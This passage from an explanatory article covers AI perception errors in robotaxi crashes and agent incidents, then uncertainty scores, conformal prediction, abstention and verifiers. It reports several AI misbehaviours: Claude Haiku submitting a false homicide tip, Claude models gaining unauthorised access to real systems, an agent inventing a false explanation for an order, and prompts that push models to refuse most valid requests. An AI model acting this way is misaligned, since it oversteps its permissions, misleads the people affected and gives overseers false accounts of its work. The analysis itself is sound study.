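Qwen2.5-VL-3B also showed the opposite combination, naming the obstacle correctly but failing on 23.3% of routes. In those failures, it usually avoided the obstacle but did not reach the goal. Hu and colleagues warn that their four categories describe outcomes, not causes. Inserting a wrong name into the model's input, as researchers did with false text in driving models, could show whether the wrong name can cause a collision, but only on routes where the obstacle is in the way.

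## Documented incidents and what their records show

In an experiment, a researcher can give a model a false sentence, keep everything else the same and see whether the action changes. After a real accident or a mistaken purchase, an investigator has only the records that survive. To establish that a false perceptual claim caused the action, the investigator needs records of what the system registered, what was really there and what the system did, as well as evidence connecting the claim to the action. Records made at the time are much better evidence of that connection than a later explanation.

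Suppose a household robot knocks over a vase. The evidence could be strong or weak:

| Grade | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| Established | The robot logged "path clear" while its camera image showed the vase, and the log shows that it planned its route from that entry |
| Plausible | The robot logged "path clear", but a wheel also slipped, which could have caused the collision by itself |
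| Unknown | The vase is broken, and the robot reports afterwards that it did not see it |

### Two crashes with good records

Two of the best-documented cases involve older self-driving software that did not use VLMs. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data and reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software never identified her as a pedestrian, labelling her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

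Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, which it used to predict the object's path. It then treated Herzberg as stationary or as travelling along a lane, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact but held off braking for a second, a delay that Uber had built in to prevent hard braking for false alarms.

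The data show the false labels and how they affected the car's predictions. Yet the NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. Investigators can therefore document a false perceptual claim in detail without naming it as the cause.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. According to Cruise's recall filing, the collision-detection software wrongly registered a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that her legs had been visible to a side camera, but the software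 did not keep track of her.

This case also counts as established. It resembles the case of the robot arm that moves to the stove without holding anything, because pulling over would have been reasonable if the state the car registered had been real.

### Cars that drove past stopped school buses

The best-known recent case turned out to be less clearly about perception. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo's robotaxis. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the investigation was prompted by a media report of a single incident, in which a robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, past its extended stop arm and close to students getting off. NHTSA judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million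 miles a week.

One might assume that the cars had failed to detect the bus or its flashing lights. Waymo gave a different explanation in December, when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the sequence is as follows:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While it waited, its software determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
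3. It drove on to get out of the way, although the bus was still loading or unloading.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles well before the trouble began. The trouble started with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's remedy was to stop the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus.

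In the filing, Waymo therefore attributes the behaviour to faulty prediction and planning. "I am blocking the bus" was a false claim about what the bus in the scene needed, not about whether it was there, so a sharper camera or a better object detector would not have corrected it. Waymo's explanation is plausible and specific, but Waymo is the manufacturer and no published logs support its account. The company also left the form's separate field for the cause blank. It linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

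Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025, but its cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. The robotaxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

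The car stopped and asked for help, and as far as the evidence shows, the false claim came only from the human assistant who replied. The exchange and the video show that the assistant's answer, "No", was wrong. The answer probably caused the car to move, since the car had been waiting for it, but the NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause or explained why the assistant gave that answer. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

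In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, known as a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. It also reports that NHTSA will try to determine what caused them. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools six.

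The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software had been in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo replaced it, while almost a year passed between the fix and the new query. At a constant weekly rate, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the fix. A lower share would suggest an improvement, but NHTSA is keeping the total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

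The later incidents show that the fix did not solve the whole problem. Some may have had the original cause, and others may have begun with a wrong answer from a person, as in Austin, or with a light the car failed to detect. The role of perception in most of these incidents is unknown.

### Closed ramps and a hidden child

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). At least three errors could produce that behaviour. A car might fail to detect the cones, detect them but not register that together they close the ramp, or register the closure and then choose a path around the cones. All three errors would look much the same from outside, so the role of perception is unknown here too.

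A collision can also look like a perception failure when the person was hidden from the car's sensors. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries. NHTSA reported that the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. If the SUV blocked the car's view, the car may have reported everything its sensors could detect, and whether it was driving slowly enough near a school at drop-off time is a question about planning.

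### False reports from computer agents

Reports about software often quote the false claim directly, because the model wrote it down. In *Kimi K3 image recognition hallucinates in Cursor*, a 2026 support forum post, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes attaching a screenshot of a profile page on Gitee, a code-hosting site, and asking for an accurate description. Kimi K3, the Chinese model the user had selected, described a Windows command window with a failed attempt to contact Google. Asked to look again, it described a leaderboard for the ARC Prize, an AI competition, with invented usernames and scores.

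The user reports that the model described the same screenshot correctly on Kimi's own website, and therefore suspects that Cursor mishandles the image before the model receives it. If no image arrived, the replies were mirages, like the descriptions of X-rays that nobody had supplied.

A project listed on the Gitee page complicates that explanation. It was called "ARC-AGI", which is also the name of the test that the ARC Prize competition is based on. The second reply may therefore have drawn on a badly degraded version of the image, or on text, because a coding tool may give the model file and folder names along with the question. The user posted the request's identifier, which Cursor could use to check what it had sent to the model.

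The post includes steps that anyone could repeat, so the false descriptions are well supported for a user report. A missing or damaged image is a plausible cause. The user reported no resulting action, so the error stayed in the text. An agent that edited code to fix the imaginary network failure would have carried the error into the code.

An agent can also state a false observation without having misread anything. In an automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, it submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our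 evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the case among several in which the company's models did things they should not have done.

The model had not seen anyone and the page did not describe a suspect, so the model's observation was false. Its cause has not been established. The model may have processed the page as if it contained a description, which would be a confabulated perception, or it may equally have written what a typical tip contains. Anthropic favours the second kind of explanation, that the model was only producing example content, but says its view may change with further analysis.

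If Anthropic is right, reading the page more accurately would not have prevented the tip. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September, ten weeks after the test.

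### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs from a grocery order that an AI agent had prepared. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the conversation that followed, based on a screenshot Smith posted. The agent confirmed it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart and that Smith had then checked out. It could not find a note explaining why it had chosen four.

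The agent next suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photograph of Smith's shopping list. Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs. The agent then concluded that it had added the eggs "without any reason".

The cause of the 72-egg order is unknown. Smith calls it a hallucination, which may be right. A model might report eggs from a blurred photograph because they are common on shopping lists, just as a planner adds a washing machine to a laundry task. But the agent might instead have copied an earlier order, or clicked too many times on the button that adds a carton. Smith's reply also does not rule out that the agent misread a line for another product as eggs. Smith's account is the only source for what the list contained.

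The agent's explanation was also a claim about an image, and if Smith is right about the list, that claim was false too. An investigator who accepted it would have wrongly recorded that the agent misread a quantity, and perhaps recommended better handwriting recognition as a fix.

Explanations like this are unreliable. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model writes a likely answer from the conversation and any notes the system has kept. The activations behind the original choice are usually gone. If the notes don't give a reason, the model can only guess at a common cause of a wrong grocery order, such as misreading the list, much as an outsider would. The guess may be right, but a fluent and apologetic answer doesn't make that more likely.

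A model's explanation can also be wrong even when it matches everything in the model's input. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. If a model in that position later reported that it had attacked only simulated computers, the error would have come from false information in its prompt, not from a misread screen.

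A reasoning trace written before the action is better evidence, because nobody has yet asked the model to explain a mistake. If Smith's agent had written "eggs, 4" while reading the photograph, the trace would show that it made a false perceptual claim. That claim would very likely have affected the order, but this would not be certain, since the experiments on driving models show that an action does not always follow from the text before it.

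Repeating the task could provide stronger evidence. Someone with the original photograph could run the same version of the agent 50 times with the photograph and 50 times with a clear typed copy of the list. If eggs appeared often with the photograph and never with the typed copy, the agent was probably misreading the photograph. If they appeared equally often with both, the cause was more likely to be the agent's memory, its instructions or the shop's website.

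### Why public records rarely identify the cause

Usually only the company could run such a test, because it holds the model, the logs and the images. The public mostly learns how the system behaved. A bystander can film a robotaxi passing a bus, and a customer can count eggs, but neither can observe what the system registered just before it acted.

Official filings do not always supply the missing information, because regulators mainly need to know whether a vehicle is safe and whether the manufacturer has repaired it. Waymo's school bus filing identifies the faulty product only as its fifth-generation driving software. It does not mention a VLM, so it cannot show whether one produced a false claim. If a system turns images directly into movement, its logs may not contain a separate claim about the scene.

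Details in incident lists can look more precise than they are. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, covers the school bus investigation and links to three press reports. It dates the incident 6 November 2026, which is the day NHTSA opened the query, not a day on which a car passed a bus. Counting such entries would measure press coverage and official action, not errors of perception.

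Errors by robots in homes and factories are even less likely to become public. After the collision in Santa Monica, Waymo had to send NHTSA a crash report within days. No one has to file a report when a home robot puts a wineglass in a cupboard instead of a dishwasher, and its owner may never learn whether it mistook the cupboard for the dishwasher. Industrial trials have no such requirement either, and companies may publish only an overall success rate, as they did for the humanoid on the Mercedes-Benz production lines.

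False perceptions would be hard to find even in complete logs. Anthropic's first search for the security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked a set that contained a fourth case. A wider search covered about 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. A false description of a screenshot has no comparable sign, because a sentence such as "There is a back arrow in the corner" reads the same whether or not the arrow exists. A person or another model has to compare the description with the image, which must still be available.

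Incidents are also reported mainly when the result is bad and visible. If an agent misreads a list and adds extra eggs, a customer who notices before paying will probably just delete them. Misreadings that do no harm are reported even less often. The known cases therefore cannot show how often false claims occur or what fraction of them lead to harm. A company could estimate both by checking a random sample of steps from its own logs against the saved images, including steps from tasks that succeeded.

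## Uncertainty estimates and the decision to abstain

After an incident, a person can check a machine's claim about an image against the saved image, but the machine has to decide whether to rely on that claim before it acts, without a correct answer to compare it with. One remedy is to score how reliable each claim is. If the score is too low, the machine *abstains*, meaning it withholds the answer or action, or asks for help.

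### Where a score can come from

Suppose a household robot has to judge from one image whether a dishwasher is open. Its software could get a score in four ways:

- It can use token probabilities. If the model gives "open" 90% and "closed" 10%, the score is 90%.
- It can ask the question ten times, with some randomness in the replies, and count how often the answers agree.
- It can ask the model to state how confident it is.
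- It can use internal signals, such as the model's activations, to look for signs that the image supports the answer.

Companies usually keep the activations of their proprietary models private, so outside developers often have to rely on the other three.

The *AUROC* is a common measure of how well a score works. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

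### Token probabilities for a click

In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities to judge clicks. The models they study write a position as fractions of the screen's width and height, such as [0.71, 0.23]. The first digit after each decimal point matters most, so the researchers compare the model's scores for 0 to 9 as that digit. If 7 has the highest score, 6 and 8 should also score fairly well, because they represent nearby positions on the screen. High scores for distant digits suggest that the model has not identified the right element.

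Their Peak Sharpness Score averages the slopes on either side of the highest digit. In that average the digits in between cancel out, so for a peak at any digit from 1 to 8 the formula reduces to:

sharpness = m × (m − average of the scores for 0 and 9)

Here m is the highest score, so the formula ignores the neighbouring digits that motivated it. It also treats the edges of the screen differently. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as the published averages suggest, a model that is certain of a 7 gets a sharpness of 1, but one that is certain of a 9 gets only 0.22. The transition icon in the slide-making task was 98% of the way across the screen, so even a model that was certain where to click would get a low sharpness.

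The table shows the average sharpness for three small models.

| Model | Correct click | Near miss | Click further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The scores have standard deviations of about 0.3, so the groups overlap heavily. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUROC for telling correct clicks from distant ones would be roughly 0.76 for UGround, 0.66 for ShowUI and 0.52 for Qwen2-VL. Scores for correct clicks and near misses did not differ significantly. This is a serious limitation because a near miss can still land on an adjacent button.

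Tao and colleagues also cropped the screenshot around the model's first guess and asked the model again. This raised ShowUI's accuracy from 75.1% to 79.0% and UGround's from 77.7% to 79.1%. But the sharpness of UGround's distant misses rose from 0.25 to 0.46, a bigger increase than for its correct clicks. A sharpness cut-off chosen before the cropping step was added would then let more wrong clicks through.

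### Agreement between descriptions of a road

Software can also compare several descriptions of the same scene. In *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three small VLMs describe each scene, then converted each description into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the few patterns that account for most of what the descriptions have in common. The part of each description that these patterns don't explain is its *residual*, and the software selects the description with the smallest residual.

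The test of this method used 300 street scenes, shrunk to about 400 by 300 pixels to provoke more errors. Of the selected descriptions, 87% contained no hallucination, compared with 71–80% of those from a single model. A debate in which the models revised their descriptions after reading each other's reached 79–82% and took 1.7–2.6 seconds per scene, while this method took 0.84 seconds. A car at 54 km/h travels almost 13 metres in that time, so the method would suit a slow check on the scene better than emergency braking.

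Most of the gain came from using different models. When all the descriptions came from one model, selecting among them helped by only 1, 2 or 7 percentage points, depending on the model. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so agreement among its descriptions is weak evidence that they are correct.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct an error that all the models share. The method may also favour omissions. If only one model mentions a pedestrian who is really there, its description differs from the others and gets a larger residual. This would not show up in the accuracy figures, because the researchers counted false sentences but not omissions.

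### Detecting a mirage before the answer

Another approach is to check whether the image is relevant to the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text. At each CLIP layer, the method compares the question with every image patch and averages the ten best matches. If the image suits the question, the match should get stronger in the later layers. A fixed formula combines the strength of the final match (50%), the match in the later layers (25%), the gain from early to late layers (15%) and the slope across all layers (10%).

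The test set has 19,004 pairs of questions and images in four equal groups: the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of a different kind, and a black image. The mirage rate is the share of all requests in which the system answers despite a wrong or black image, so it cannot exceed 75%. Without a detector, 14 VLMs had rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. The CLIP method cut the rate to 7.5%. An ensemble that combined it with a blank-image test and the VLM's own judgement of whether the image fits had a rate of 5.9–7.2%.

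The detector also refuses valid questions, and the published accuracy figures imply an upper limit on how many. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ensemble can be compared with simply asking the model to judge the image before it answers:

| | Claude's own judgement | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or black image, but the system answers | 15% | 8% |
| Right image, but the system refuses | at most 3% | at most 22% |

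A working robot nearly always receives the right image. If ten images in a thousand were wrong or black, Claude's judgement would let through one or two mirages and refuse up to 28 valid requests. The ensemble would let through about one mirage and refuse up to 222 valid requests. Many users would reasonably prefer the simpler check, Claude's judgement.

The CLIP method also tests only whether the image is relevant. It could catch a failed camera or a picture of the wrong room, but a photograph of the right kitchen would pass whether or not the dishwasher in the model's answer was there. The method also has trouble distinguishing similar images. On one set of chest X-rays, the CLIP score was no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another patient's.

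### Why confident errors get through

Miah and colleagues tried several other signals on the same problem, which shows how much the source of a score matters.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement across four rewordings of the question | 0.550 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.606 |
| The model's own judgement of whether the image fits | 0.824 |
| CLIP method, with a check for blank images | 0.880 |
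| Probe on the model's activations | 0.903 |

The rows cover somewhat different subsets of the data, so small differences between them mean little. The probe's result also depended on the choice of layer and fell to 0.813 at another layer.

The low score for repeated answers has a simple explanation. The researchers used *semantic entropy*, which groups answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

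entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group) × log(share)

Repeating the question only helps when the model's answers vary. If a robot that has never visited the bathroom answers "dry" ten times out of ten, all the answers fall into one group and the entropy is 0, the lowest possible uncertainty. A strong language prior can produce the same false answer every time and give its words a high probability.

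### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 90% of the claims that a calibrated model makes with 90% confidence are true. To measure calibration error, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs questions about road scenes, using both clear and degraded images. On one set of questions, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its calibration error from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident in every group of answers used to calculate that error, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Its confidence therefore did not fall with its accuracy under that assumption,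 since it was about 92% with clear images and 93% with glare.

A model can also be well calibrated while its uncertainty score is useless for deciding which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score. DriveFusionQA, which its developers trained for driving questions, came close to this on French driving theory questions. It had the lowest calibration error of the five models, 13.5 points, but its uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance level. Alpamayo 1.5's AUROC was 0.57 on the same questions. The models were answering questions, not driving, so these results do not show how the uncertainty scores would affect a car's path.

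### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns uncalibrated scores into a shortlist that contains the right option with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer tries a robot's planner on nine tasks and records the probability that it gave to the right next step in each:

95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 10%

The engineer wants the shortlist to contain the right step in at least 80% of new tasks. The cut-off is the kth highest of these probabilities, where N is the number of tasks and k is rounded up if necessary:

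k = (N + 1) × 0.8 = 10 × 0.8 = 8

The eighth highest is 30%, so the shortlist for each new task contains every step with a probability of at least 30%. This works because a new task from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten tasks, and in eight of those places the right step reaches the cut-off.

The robot acts if the shortlist has one entry and asks for help otherwise. Suppose a user tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two on the counter. The planner might give the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%. Both make the shortlist, so the robot asks which one. If the user had asked for the plastic bowl and the planner gave it 90%, the robot would go ahead.

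*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that applies this method to robots that plan in words. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here" and sets the cut-off using 400 labelled examples. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials and completed 76% of the tasks, since its movements sometimes failed. Without help, it had the right plan in 62% of trials and completed 51% of the tasks.

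The robot needed help in 67% of those trials. On a longer sorting task it met its target of 75%, but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. With a weaker language model, the robot still met the target by asking more often. The guarantee limits how often the shortlist omits the right step, but it doesn't limit how much help the robot needs.

The guarantee also assumes that the text describing the scene is correct. Suppose the only bowl on the counter is metal, but the description calls it plastic. The planner may assign 97% confidence to "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and the robot will act without asking.

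An engineer could include such mistakes in the calibration tasks, but this has limited benefit. If confident misreadings affected fewer than 20% of tasks, the robot could act on every one of them and still meet its target, which allows it to fail on 20% of tasks. If they affected clearly more than 20%, the cut-off would fall almost to zero, and the robot would ask about nearly everything.

### Later versions and changed conditions

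KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removes this assumption. The robot's policy proposes several movements, and a second model predicts where each would lead. A VLM then compares written descriptions of the predicted results with the instruction and produces a shortlist, which can include "none of the above". If the shortlist contains one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several, the robot asks the user what they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. The paper reports a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods that do not calibrate the VLM. A false prediction of where a movement leads could still mislead the VLM.

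The newest example, *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), has a robot search unfamiliar homes for an object such as a bed or toilet. A VLM scores each direction the robot could take, with a cut-off set using 500 simulated searches. If no direction meets the cut-off, the robot abstains in an easy way, by turning back and trying another route. In two sets of simulated homes, this method had relative success rates 6.2% and 12.4% higher than always following the highest raw score. The gain on a real robot was 24.9%, but over 24 searches that is at most about five extra successes.

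The guarantee is only that, in at least 70% of simulated searches, the cut-off should never rule out a step on the best-scoring route to the object. The researchers set this figure at 55% for the real robot. The guarantee does not cover the separate query used to decide whether the object is in view. If the VLM mistook an armchair for a toilet, the search would end at the armchair.

All such guarantees require new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose the robot in the nine-task example starts working in dim light, and the right step's probability falls below 30% in four tasks out of ten. The shortlist then contains the right step only 60% of the time, although the engineer chose 80%. Chen and colleagues calibrated their real robot in a simulator set up to resemble it, so the 55% holds only to the extent that simulated homes match real ones. Glare had much the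 same effect on Qwen3.5-9B, changing its accuracy but not its confidence.

The planner in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* monitors for "hallucinated certainty", the paper's term for when a VLM is confident from a distance but becomes less so as the robot approaches. This could expose a cupboard that the VLM has mistaken for a dishwasher, but only if the VLM's answer changes when the robot gets closer.

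### When to abstain

A score becomes useful once it is combined with the costs of acting and abstaining. If acting correctly costs nothing, a machine should act only if:

P(error) × cost of an error < cost of abstaining

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives the highest acceptable chance of error:

P(error) < cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error

The cost of an error is an average over all errors, including the many that turn out to be harmless. The costs in this table are invented.

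| Situation | Cost of an error | Cost of abstaining | Act if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot admits it has not seen the bathroom floor | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Car slows down on a motorway | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Car stops on a motorway | 100 | 40 | 40% |

If the bathroom floor has a 5% chance of being wet, the robot should not answer "dry", even though it would be right 95% of the time. Stopping on the motorway is dangerous, so a car that can only continue or stop should tolerate far more doubt before it stops. An intermediate response such as slowing down is useful because it lets the car be cautious with less risk than stopping.

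The rule depends on an accurate probability. If the robot's score for the bathroom answer implies a 1% chance of error but the true chance is 10%, the robot will answer, with an expected penalty of 10, when the penalty for abstaining is only 2.

### How often models abstain

People often ask questions that a robot cannot answer. For AbstainEQA, Wu and colleagues showed 50 people videos of homes and collected 500 questions they might ask a robot. Of these, 32.4% lacked context that the robot would need. The researchers sorted such questions into five categories, wrote 1,636 examples and paired them with the same number of answerable questions. The table shows *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model or person abstained.

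| Category | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailability | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 86.30% | 99.10% |
| Actionability limitation | What is inside a closed box? | 60.90% | 98.74% |
| False presupposition | What is the teddy bear on the bed made of? (There is no teddy bear.) | 39.71% | 94.19% |
| Preference dependence | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 15.12% | 75.23% |
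| Referential underspecification | "What is on the white cabinet?" (There are several.) | 4.40% | 88.55% |
| All | | 42.79% | 91.17% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best of the six models. GPT-5 abstained on 22.19% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.04%. Only some failures to abstain involve confabulated perception. A model that names the material of a teddy bear that isn't there has probably invented the bear, while one that calls a painting beautiful has given an opinion. The abstention rate on questions with false presuppositions is therefore a better measure of false perception than the overall rate.

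Larger models abstained more often within the Qwen families, but size did not explain the differences between families, since the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat GPT-5. Reasoning before answering lowered recall from 31.3% to 21.7% for the largest Qwen3-VL model and from 44.1% to 43.1% for Gemini.

A prompt that told Qwen2.5-VL-7B about abstaining raised recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained, from 28.6% to 75.9%, but lowered precision, the share of its abstentions that were justified, from 76.9% to 56.8%. Together these figures imply that it refused 58% of the answerable questions, up from 9%. A more detailed prompt had an even stronger effect on HM-EQA, a system that explores a home before it answers. The published percentages are consistent with HM-EQA abstaining on 183 of 184 unanswerable questions and on all 184 answerable ones.

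We can use the abstention rule to judge whether such a prompt is worth using. Suppose a robot gets 1,000 questions, and 324 of them lack context, as in the survey. With the first prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would give about 153 fewer unsupported answers and abstain 484 more times, including 331 times when it could have answered. That is about 3.2 extra abstentions for each unsupported answer avoided, so the prompt is worth using if the penalty for an unsupported answer is more than 3.2 times the penalty for an abstention. It would be worth using if those penalties were 100 and 2, but not if they were 100 and 40.

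### Learning the words instead of the scene

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of when to abstain. Its recall rose from 26.9% to 83.3%, with a precision of 89.1%. The images seem to have contributed little to these results, because the model did about as well when the researchers trained it with random images or none. A simple program that only counted words reached a recall of 85.1%.

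The trained model had learned that questions containing certain words, such as "who", usually call for abstention. It gave the same response to the same question in different homes, even when only one home contained the answer. The robot in the bathroom example needs to base its decision on what it has observed, because it can answer "Is the bathroom floor wet?" only after it has looked.

This is partly a flaw in the examples, since people worded the answerable and unanswerable questions differently. Training data that paired the same question with two scenes would remove this difference in wording. *Semantic Flip* (2026) describes a method trained on artificially altered examples that cover only three of AbstainEQA's five categories, and argues from this limited coverage that the method learns a more general signal than particular words. However, most of the benefit came from the altered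 questions, so it is unclear how much the method relies on the image.

### Results on newer models

More recent robot planners still abstain too rarely by default. Yeke and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 39.0% of 6,069 instructions where it should have, the highest rate among six models. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5%. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 had similar rates, and more reasoning lowered them. In 702 of GPT-5.4's failures, the model treated an uncertain object as visually confirmed and used it in its plan.

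Prompts made a large difference here too. Adding an explicit abstention policy and examples raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in this test called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. Given the HM-EQA results, a matching test on ordinary instructions is needed to show whether these gains are an improvement.

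*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares how often eight recent models abstained on multiple-choice science questions with and without the right answer among the options, although the questions had no images. When the right answer was present, the abstention rate ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models at 36.1–48.5% and the Gemini models at about 6%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the rates by only 1.5–11.1 percentage points. Some abstentions on answerable questions may have been sensible, because a model that does not know the answer should not guess.

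### What caution costs

If a robot asks for approval too often, its owner learns to give it without looking, which weakens the safeguard when the robot is right to ask. People may also switch off a system that refuses a fifth of their valid requests.

Designers sometimes deliberately make a self-driving car less cautious, as Uber did with the one-second braking delay in the car that hit Elaine Herzberg. Without the delay, the car might have braked hard for imaginary obstacles and risked being hit from behind. A better estimate of whether an obstacle is real would reduce both this risk and the risk of braking too late, while changing how confident the car must be before it brakes reduces one risk but increases the other.

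The person a machine asks for help can also be wrong. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the human helper answers correctly, but the Waymo robotaxi in Austin got a wrong answer when it asked about the school bus. If a helper is wrong 10% of the time, an error causes a loss of 100, and the helper's time counts as a loss of 2, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 10% × 100 = 12. The machine should then ask only when its own chance of error is above 12%, rather than the 2% that would apply if the helper were always right.

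## Checking the world before and after acting

A confidence score usually comes from the same model, and often the same image, as the claim it rates. A *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether a claim is true or a step succeeded. It can gather its own evidence before an action, after it, or once the agent reports that the whole task is done.

### Three loops

Take the agent that reads the total on invoice 4 as 1,380 when it is really 1,830. A check before acting could run like this:

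1. The agent states the claim that its next action depends on, "Invoice 4 totals 1,380".
2. The verifier gets the total in another way, such as by extracting the text from the invoice file.
3. If the two numbers match, the agent types the total. If they differ, it opens the invoice again or asks the user.

If the verifier in step 2 is the same model looking at the same screenshot, it has no new evidence and may repeat the mistake. A robot can get new evidence by moving its camera, or by pulling gently on a door to find out whether it is open.

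A check after acting tests whether the action had its intended effect:

1. The agent records what should change. The bank's list of transactions should show a new payment of 1,380.
2. It makes the payment.
3. The verifier looks up the transaction.
4. If the payment is missing, the agent finds out why before it tries again.

Comparing the expected result with the actual one after acting would catch a click that missed the "Pay" button, but not the misread total, because the expected and actual payments are both 1,380. A force sensor in a robot's wrist can show that the gripper is carrying no weight, even if the camera's view is blocked.

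A judge of the whole task starts when the agent reports that it has finished:

1. The verifier turns the request into requirements, such as twenty totals that match the invoices and twenty payments.
2. It looks for evidence on each one.
3. It accepts the run, rejects it or abstains.

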